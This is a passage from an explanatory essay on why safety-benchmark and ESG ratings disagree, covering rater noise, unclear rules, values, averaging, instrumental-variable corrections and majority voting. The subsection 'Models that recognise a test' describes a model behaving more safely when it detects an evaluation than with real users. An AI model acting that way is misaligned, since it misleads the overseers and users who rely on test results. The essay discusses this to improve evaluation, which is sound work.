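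Discussion among raters is a weaker version of this test. For *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026), two people labelled posts from the social network Bluesky and initially disagreed on 31 posts in a random sample. They settled 21 by discussing them and refining the guidelines, and a third person decided the other 10. Some of the 21 may have been simple slips or cases where one person gave way to the other, so the count doesn't measure how often the rules were unclear.

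Some researchers clarify the rules first and then treat any remaining disagreement as genuine. *Can LLM Annotators Match Human Consistency?* (2026) did this after a pilot with about 50 samples. As evidence that the final guidelines were clear, it reports that all five annotators chose different labels in only about 1% of cases. But five people choosing at random from five labels would all differ only about 4% of the time. An unclear rule is also more likely to have two plausible readings than five, which would split the annotators three to two.

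Clarifying the rule may not work with automated judges, because they don't always follow it. *Adversarial Pragmatics for AI Safety Evaluation* (Reynolds, 2026) describes an experiment in which Alloula and colleagues gave judges modified definitions of safety. The judges changed an average of 5% of their verdicts, but following the new definitions required changing more than 15%. They adapted more than twice as well when the researchers presented the same task as neutral classification. If two automated judges still disagree after receiving the same definition, one or both may be using a definition of safety learned in training.

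**Looking for stable traits.** Disagreement that remains after raters repeat the task and are given a clear rule may come from values. If so, each rater's judgments should be consistent. For example, a rater who considers frank answers about sex unsafe for teenagers should judge many such answers unsafe, including new ones, and that rater's response to a separate question about values should help predict those judgments.

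The regressions by Saakyan and colleagues come closest to this test because they compare each rater's general harshness, estimated from many ratings, with cultural zones based on a separate survey of values. The roughly 95% of the variation that cultural zone didn't explain may reflect differences in values within a culture, but also differences in how raters use the scale or interpret the instructions. Surveying each rater's own values would be a better test than using their country's average values.

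Stable scores can also be misleading, because a rater may misread the rubric the same way every time. This could explain why a psychiatrist in the study by Jafari and colleagues gave nearly every answer the same score for boundaries. Raters can also agree on the rule but disagree about what a text means. In *ToxiREX*, Schouten, Markov and Vossen (2026) had native speakers describe what Reddit comments implied and found that many apparent disagreements were defensible alternative readings.

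None of these studies ran all three tests on the same raters and answers, so we still don't know how much of the disagreement in any one set of safety labels comes from noise, from unclear rules and from values.

### What each method can identify

An analyst can use these methods to show that two benchmarks give different results because only one covers medical advice, and to calculate how much of the gap this explains. The scores can't show whether medical advice belongs in a test of harmlessness, because that depends on what people want the test for.

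| Method | What it identifies | What it cannot identify |
|---|---|---|
| Sorting prompts into shared categories | Harms that only one benchmark covers | Which harms a benchmark should cover |
| Rescoring the same answers with each judge | The judge's effect on scores | Which judge is right |
| Applying common weights | The effect of different priorities on the total | Whose priorities are right |
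| Shapley averaging | A share for each change that doesn't depend on the order | Why the changes interact |
| Generalizability theory | Whether judges are stricter with all models or only with some | Whether the scores measure the intended construct |
| Correlations between benchmarks, and item response theory | Whether benchmarks behave like measures of one trait | Whether weak agreement comes from definitions or from poor measurement |
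| Repeating the rating | Inconsistency within one rater | Whether stable differences come from values or from readings of the rule |
| Clarifying the rule | Disagreement that detailed guidelines remove | Whether raters agree with the rule |
| Comparing raters by stable traits | Differences between groups that persist across many answers | Values that differ within a group |

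## When averaging ratings helps and when it misleads

Averaging several ratings reduces random error, because one rater's overestimate tends to cancel another's underestimate. It does not reduce an error that all the raters share. Investors already combine sources. *The evolving landscape of ESG ratings and data products* (Pfaff and Utermarck, 2026) reports a survey in which asset owners and managers used about six ESG providers each, whereas users of credit ratings typically rely on two or three agencies. How much six ratings improve on one depends on how correlated their errors are.

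### The arithmetic of averaging

Suppose $n$ raters measure the same quality, and each rating is the true value plus an error. Every rater's error has variance $s^2$, and the errors of any two raters have correlation $r$. The error variance of the average is the sum of $n$ variances and $n(n-1)$ covariances, divided by $n^2$:

$$\frac{n s^2 + n(n-1)\,r s^2}{n^2} = s^2\left[r + \frac{1-r}{n}\right]$$

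Adding raters shrinks only the second term in the brackets. The table shows how much of one rater's error variance remains in the average.

| Error correlation | 3 raters | 5 raters | 20 raters | No limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 20% | 5% | 0% |
| 0.3 | 53% | 44% | 34% | 30% |
| 0.6 | 73% | 68% | 62% | 60% |
| 0.9 | 93% | 92% | 91% | 90% |

If raters' errors have a correlation of 0.3, averaging five raters leaves 44% of a single rater's error variance, and adding more raters can't reduce it below 30%. About 3.3 raters with independent errors would reach that same limit.

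An average can be less accurate than the ratings of the most accurate rater. If one rater's error variance is 1, another's is 9 and their errors are independent, the average has an error variance of $(1 + 9)/4 = 2.5$. Weighting the first rater's ratings 0.9 and the second's 0.1 would reduce it to 0.9, but an analyst has to know how noisy each rater is to find those weights.

The $r$ in the formula is the correlation between raters' errors, which can't be calculated from the correlation between their ratings alone. The six ESG agencies' ratings had an average correlation of 0.54. If their errors are independent, about 88% of the variance in the average of all six reflects real differences between firms. If their errors have a correlation of 0.3, only 56% does. Both cases are consistent with the 0.54 correlation, because accuracy and shared errors both increase agreement.

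### Panels of automated judges

Jeon and colleagues labelled an answer harmful if more than half of their seven automated judges flagged it, and expected the vote to average out the judges' individual biases. Voting can work very well when judges err independently. If each judge is right on 80% of answers, the majority vote is right on about 90% with three judges and 94% with five. But if all the judges fail on the same answers, the majority is right on only 80%.

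The seven judges came from only three model families. Three ran on Claude models, three were Llama models from Meta or ran on one, and one ran on GPT-4o-mini. A shared model doesn't guarantee shared errors, since two judges that ran on Claude Haiku 4.5 hardly agreed. The only way to measure how strongly the judges' errors correlate is to have people label a sample of answers and check which ones each judge gets wrong.

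A vote also treats a difference in definition as noise. If four judges apply a policy that allows a cruel joke about a coworker and three flag any compliance with a harmful request, the panel passes the joke. If one of the four were replaced by a judge who applies the other three's rule, the panel would flag it. The verdict depends on how the judges were chosen, and adding judges in the same proportions would only make the verdict more predictable.

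Even a technical fault can change a label. Jeon and colleagues labeled an answer harmful if more than half of the judges flagged it, and they didn't count judges that returned no valid verdict. An answer flagged by four of seven judges would be labeled harmful. If one of those four returned no valid verdict, only three of the remaining six would have flagged the answer, and it would be labeled safe.

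Their final test doesn't show that the majority vote is more accurate than the individual voters. They trained classifiers on the majority labels and tested them on 42,899 answers to new requests from two benchmarks, but they labeled each answer with the benchmark's label for the request. If a model refused a harmful request, its safe answer was still labeled harmful.

### Models that recognise a test

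Some errors arise before any judge sees an answer. A model may detect that a prompt comes from a test and behave more carefully than it would with a real user. Suppose a model complies with 4% of harmful requests in ordinary use but with only 1% of those it detects as tests. Ten benchmarks that it detects as tests would each give a rate of about 1%, and so would their average. This agreement would look like evidence of accuracy, and better judges wouldn't help, because the answers don't represent the model's ordinary behaviour.

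This error can also reverse a ranking. If another model complies with 2% of harmful requests in both settings, all ten benchmarks would rank it less safe than the first model, even though it complies half as often in real use.

A model may identify a request as a possible test and still behave as usual, so its scores aren't necessarily wrong. Researchers can check by comparing its behaviour on matched requests that differ in how much they look like a test. They can also use evidence from outside testing. AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* describes three parts of oversight: auditing models before deployment, monitoring them during use and investigating incidents afterwards. Monitoring has errors too, such as missed incidents, but they are unlikely to be the same as the errors in benchmarks. Records of real use could therefore add more information than another benchmark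 would.

### Using one rating to correct another

Researchers often want to know how strongly ESG performance relates to something else, such as stock returns. Noise in a rating makes the relationship look weaker than it is, which statisticians call attenuation bias. In *ESG Confusion and Stock Returns*, Berg, Koelbel and colleagues (2022) correct for this by using some agencies' ratings as instruments for another's. An instrument here is a second noisy measure of the same quality.

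Let $Y$ be a firm's true ESG performance, $s_i = Y + \eta_i$ agency $i$'s rating with its error $\eta_i$, and $\beta$ the true effect of $Y$ on the stock return $R$. Leaving other influences aside, an ordinary regression of returns on the rating estimates

$$\beta_{\text{OLS}} = \beta\,\frac{\operatorname{Var}(Y)}{\operatorname{Var}(Y) + \operatorname{Var}(\eta_i)}$$

If half of the variance in the rating is noise, the estimate is half of $\beta$. But if two agencies' errors are independent, the covariance between their ratings contains only $\operatorname{Var}(Y)$. Using agency $j$ as the instrument therefore gives

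$$\beta_{\text{IV}} = \frac{\operatorname{Cov}(R, s_j)}{\operatorname{Cov}(s_i, s_j)} = \frac{\beta \operatorname{Var}(Y)}{\operatorname{Var}(Y)} = \beta$$

With several instruments, the researchers first predict one agency's rating from the others' and then regress returns on the prediction.

They applied this to seven agencies' ratings of 1,297 firms from 2015 to 2020. The coefficients rose by a median factor of 2.1. For returns over the next month, MSCI's coefficient doubled and Refinitiv's tripled. As a check, the researchers repeated the analysis for returns two and three months ahead. The corrections were about the same size each time, as expected, because the noise in a rating doesn't depend on which month's returns are used.

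The two estimates also give the share of a rating's variance that is noise, $1 - \beta_{\text{OLS}}/\beta_{\text{IV}}$. This share ranged from 23.7% to 98.5% across agencies in the July 2024 revision, and a factor of 2.1 corresponds to about 52%. Earlier figures were higher. The 2021 version of *ESG Confusion and Stock Returns* put the downward bias at about 60%, and Berg and colleagues wrote in *The Signal in the Noise* that noise made up more than 60% of the score.

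The correction depends on four assumptions:

- The agencies' ratings are correlated with one another.
- An agency's errors are unrelated to the firm's true performance.
- Its errors are also unrelated to anything else that affects returns.
- Different agencies' errors are unrelated to each other.

The agencies' ratings easily meet the first condition. The last condition is the most doubtful, because agencies may use the same data or fill gaps in the same way. According to *The Signal in the Noise*, the data provider Trucost estimated about 80% of the figures it supplied for companies' direct emissions and emissions from purchased energy. Two agencies that rely on the same estimate will share any error in it.

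These assumptions are harder to defend because of the rater effect, the tendency of one agency's scores for a firm to move together across categories. If the effect comes from something specific to one agency, such as an analyst who admires the firm, it only adds noise that the other agencies' ratings can correct. But if several agencies mark down firms that ignore their questionnaires, the agencies' errors will be correlated. If the firms that answer are also larger or better managed, the errors may be related to returns as well. In either case, an agency's score in one category would be a poor instrument for its score in another.

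Berg and colleagues test for such problems by comparing the estimates that different instruments produce. If all the instruments are valid, the estimates should agree apart from chance. If the estimates don't agree, the researchers drop instruments until the remaining estimates do. For stock returns, the test usually rejected Moody's.

In a simulation where the true coefficient was 0.5, researchers generated four ratings, one of them much noisier than the rest. They used the other three as instruments to correct the noisy rating, and varied how strongly its error correlated with that of one instrument.

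| Error correlation | Noisy rating alone | Average of all four | Corrected with all three instruments | Corrected without the faulty instrument |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.060 | 0.307 | 0.530 | 0.524 |
| 0.3 | 0.060 | 0.290 | 0.290 | 0.524 |
| 0.5 | 0.060 | 0.280 | 0.193 | 0.524 |

Averaging helps a great deal but leaves much of the bias. The correction removes nearly all of the bias, but it can do worse than averaging if a faulty instrument stays in. The test rejected the faulty instrument in both of the lower rows. A principal component, which weights the ratings so that their total varies as much as possible, recovered only about 0.08 in every row because it gave the most weight to the noisiest rating.

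The test cannot detect an error that every rating shares, because all the instruments then give the same wrong estimate and pass. Berg and colleagues consider this an unlikely special case for ESG ratings. A shared error is easier to imagine in safety benchmarks, since a model that behaves better whenever it recognises a test would distort all of them in the same direction. General capability could also affect the errors of many benchmarks at once.

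The correction also treats disagreement about values as noise. Berg and colleagues define the true rating as one based on error-free indicators, weighted as a representative ESG investor would weight them. An agency that gives lobbying more weight than this investor would is therefore treated as in error. This simplification is reasonable for studying stock prices, which reflect the combined views of many investors, but it is harder to accept in a safety score for a particular hospital or school, whose priorities may be very different from the average user's.

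### When disagreement carries information

Raters who examine different subjects may disagree completely and still give their users more information than raters who agree. Azarmsa and Shapiro, in *The Market for ESG Ratings*, show this with a model of two agencies, two unrelated categories and one investor. Each agency has limited effort. It can specialise in one category, which reveals a firm's performance there perfectly, or divide its effort equally, which gives it a 50% chance of detecting good performance in each.

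In their example, a project has a 50% chance of performing well in each of two categories. It earns a financial return of 120. The investor values it at 100 more than that if it performs well in both categories, and 200 less otherwise. Investing is therefore worth 220 to the investor in one case in four and −80 in the rest. That is an average loss of 5, so without ratings the investor would stay out.

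If the agencies specialise in different categories, the investor can identify every good project, and the ratings are worth $\tfrac{1}{4} \times 220 = 55$. If both agencies split their effort across categories, at least one detects good performance in a given category 75% of the time, so they identify a good project only $0.75^2 \approx 56\%$ of the time. The table also includes the case where both specialise in the same category, and shows the correlation between what the two agencies' ratings imply about the project.

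| What the agencies examine | Correlation | Value to the investor |
|---|---|---|
| Different categories | 0 | 55 |
| Both categories, with effort divided equally | 0.30 | 31 |
| The same category | 1 | 35 |

The two agencies' ratings are most valuable when they agree least. If a regulator forced both agencies to examine the same category, their ratings would agree perfectly but lose more than a third of their value.

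Competition can push agencies away from specialising. Suppose the investor cares three times as much about ESG performance. Good news about one category is then not enough to justify investing, so a specialist's rating is worthless by itself. The agency with less power to set prices does better by covering both categories, and the other follows. This investor ends up with ratings worth 59 instead of the 105 that two specialists would have provided. Makers of safety benchmarks may feel a similar pressure, since a benchmark that covers many harms is useful on its own, but most don't sell their results and the analogy is loose.

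The argument also applies to measurement. To assess workplace safety, one agency could count injuries and another could count training sessions. In an extension of the model, Azarmsa and Shapiro find that the investor learns most when the agencies use different methods. Some of the 56% of ESG disagreement that comes from measurement may therefore be useful too.

But the model assumes that agencies report truthfully and publish a separate rating for each category. If they published only totals, the investor would find it harder to combine what the agencies know. The model also leaves out differences in weights between agencies. And specialisation plainly doesn't explain some disagreements, such as whether a company's chair is also its chief executive. Azarmsa and Shapiro accept that noise and poor measurement also cause disagreement, and conclude that the amount of disagreement is a poor guide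 to the quality of ratings.

### What to standardise

Berg and colleagues reach a similar conclusion in *The Signal in the Noise*. They want regulators to standardise what companies disclose, but not how agencies rate them, because a standard rating would lock in an imperfect measure, make it easier for companies to manipulate, and remove the incentive to improve it. They also want agencies to publish their methods and sort their scores into the same categories, so that users can easily switch between agencies. Agencies would then agree on the facts and differ only in their opinions.

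European law largely follows this approach. According to Pfaff and Utermarck of the International Capital Market Association, the EU regulation on ESG ratings, which applies from July 2026, requires agencies to disclose their methods, their data sources and the weights they give the environmental, social and governance components. Agencies must also state whether a rating concerns financial risk to the company, the company's effect on the world, or both. The regulation does not require them to use the same methods. India went further by requiring ratings to reflect conditions in the Indian market, and several global providers then withdrew or restructured their products there.

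For safety benchmarks, the closest equivalent to company disclosure is a public set of prompts and model answers, with the settings used to generate the answers. Benchmark makers could also agree on a list of harm categories and publish each judge's version, instructions and cutoff. Anyone could then rescore the answers under another definition of harm. Research on corporate disclosure suggests that this wouldn't necessarily bring the scores closer together. It would still make the reasons for disagreement much easier to find.

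Using the same judge for every benchmark would be a mistake if the aim is accuracy. Scores would agree more, but the judge's errors would be perfectly correlated across benchmarks, so averaging the benchmarks could no longer reduce them. Developers could also train their models to satisfy that one judge.

A single fixed procedure still makes sense when a rule or contract sets a limit. If a law allows at most 1% harmful answers, a developer needs to know in advance which prompts, judge and cutoff will be used to decide whether its model complies. The regulator can fix these for the legal test while researchers continue to measure harm in other ways, which would also let them discover if the legal test had stopped working.

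### What a majority vote erases

Human labels make this problem worse because people disagree about values as well as making mistakes. Suppose 30% of people would consistently rate an answer unsafe. In a panel of three random people, there is a 22% chance that the majority votes "unsafe". With eleven people the chance falls to 8%, and with a hundred it is close to zero. Adding people would help correct random errors, but here it removes the minority's view more reliably. If the same people are in the minority on many answers, the finished benchmark may reflect almost none of their views.

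Developers often show raters two answers, ask which is better, and fit a model that gives each answer a score $u$, so that the difference between two scores predicts how often raters prefer one to the other. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved that when raters differ in ways the data do not record, this procedure ranks answers by a voting rule called Borda count. An answer's Borda count is the share of raters who prefer it to each alternative, added up over all the alternatives.

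The reason is visible in the standard version of the model. If raters compare every pair equally often, the best-fitting scores satisfy

$$\sum_{b \neq a} \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(u_a - u_b)}} = \sum_{b \neq a} p(a, b)$$

for every answer $a$, where $p(a,b)$ is the share of raters who prefer $a$ to $b$. The left side is the number of wins the model predicts for $a$, and the right side is its Borda count. Predicted wins increase with the score, so the answer with the higher Borda count gets the higher score.

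For example, a teenager asks a model about drugs, and the model could answer frankly, answer cautiously or refuse. Among raters, 60% rank the frank answer first, the cautious answer second and refusal last. The other 40% rank the cautious answer first, refusal second and the frank answer last.

| Answer | Preferred to frank | Preferred to cautious | Preferred to refusal | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
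| Frank | – | 60% | 60% | 1.2 |
| Cautious | 40% | – | 100% | 1.4 |
| Refusal | 40% | 0% | – | 0.4 |

The cautious answer gets the highest score, although 60% of raters prefer the frank one. If the developer leaves refusals out of the data, the frank answer wins. The cautious answer may well be a sensible compromise, since nobody ranks it last, but the developer never decided to compromise. The cautious answer scores highest because of the fitting procedure and the other answers that happened to be in the comparisons.

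### Alternatives to the vote

The simplest alternative is to keep the whole distribution of labels. An answer that 30% of raters consider unsafe then stays distinct from one that no rater considers unsafe, and adding raters makes the 30% estimate more precise. Siththaranjan and colleagues apply this idea to comparisons between answers by estimating a range of scores for each one. The distribution still doesn't show why raters disagree. An even split could mean that two halves firmly disagree or that every rater is unsure, and only repeated ratings by the same raters can distinguish the two.

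Reporting results separately for different groups shows whose view a vote would override. If 60% of parents but 20% of other adults consider an answer unsafe for teenagers, a school will want both numbers. However, such results need many raters in each group. Group averages also can't stand in for individual views, because most of the variation in how harshly people rate is within demographic and cultural groups.

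A different approach keeps a single score but adjusts it for each rater's severity. In *VETSCORE*, Kartáč, Tovarys and colleagues (2026) had 18 veterinary students, recent graduates and practitioners rate claims from AI answers to veterinary questions. Three people rated each claim from 1 to 5 for the harm that could result if it was wrong and a vet acted on it. For example, a drug dose scores 5 and the name of a statistical test scores 1. Agreement between raters, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was only about 0.46.

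Simple averages would have distorted the scores of some claims because different people rated different claims. Suppose some raters always score one point higher than the rest. Two equally harmful claims might then receive different scores, with 3, 3 and 3 from a panel with none of these raters and 3, 4 and 4 from a panel with two. The averages would be 3.0 and 3.7 entirely because of who rated each claim.

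Kartáč and colleagues used the partial credit model, which belongs to a family of methods named after the statistician Georg Rasch:

$$\ln \frac{P(\text{score } k)}{P(\text{score } k-1)} = \theta_c - \tau_{jk}$$

Here $\theta_c$ is the harm potential of claim $c$, and $\tau_{jk}$ is the point at which rater $j$ is equally likely to choose $k$ or $k-1$. This follows item response theory, with claims in place of the models being tested and raters in place of the prompts. A rater with low thresholds gives high scores easily, so a 4 from that rater is weaker evidence that a claim is harmful. The rating model fitted the scores acceptably, so the researchers concluded that raters disagreed mainly because some were consistently more severe than others, not because they were careless.

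Adjusting for rater severity makes the most difference when the panel of raters changes from item to item. If everyone rates every item, a constant difference in severity cancels out of comparisons, as it does with automated judges. The adjustment also assumes that all raters would put the claims in the same underlying order. If two vets disagree about whether a painful side effect is worse than a delayed diagnosis, shifting their thresholds can't reconcile them. Even when raters agree on the order, a severe rater may tolerate less risk. Adjusting for that makes claims easier to compare, but removes a difference in values that matters when deciding how much risk is acceptable.

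Kartáč and colleagues averaged three yes-or-no labels on whether a source supported each claim, instead of taking a majority vote. Two "yes" labels out of three became 0.67 rather than "yes", so the result still reflected some of the disagreement, even with a small panel.

### A rule for each source of disagreement

Averaging reduces independent noise, such as random variation in a model's answers, slips by annotators, and the luck of which prompts a benchmark includes within a category. Before adding more raters, an analyst should estimate the correlation between raters' errors on a labelled sample. If it is 0.6, going from five raters to twenty removes only six more percentage points of the error variance, and the money is better spent on a different kind of evidence.

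If several judges share a bias, such as flagging refusals because they mention bombs, their instructions or the judges themselves need to change. If raters are guessing because the guidelines don't cover quotation, the guidelines need a rule for it, and the raters need to label the answers again. If some raters are consistently harsher than others, the problem is easier to fix, because the analyst can estimate the difference and adjust the scores.

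When benchmarks differ in scope, reporting their scores separately is more useful than averaging them. A hospital can use a medical-advice score that a publisher can ignore, but it can't recover that score from an average of benchmarks that mostly test something else. An average can also hide a bad result on one harm behind a good result on another.

Benchmarks should also report differences of values separately. Ratings can show what share of raters object to an answer, but whoever is responsible for the service should decide how large a share counts. A service for 13-year-olds might block any answer that 30% of parents consider unsafe, while a service for adults might block only answers that most of its users object to.
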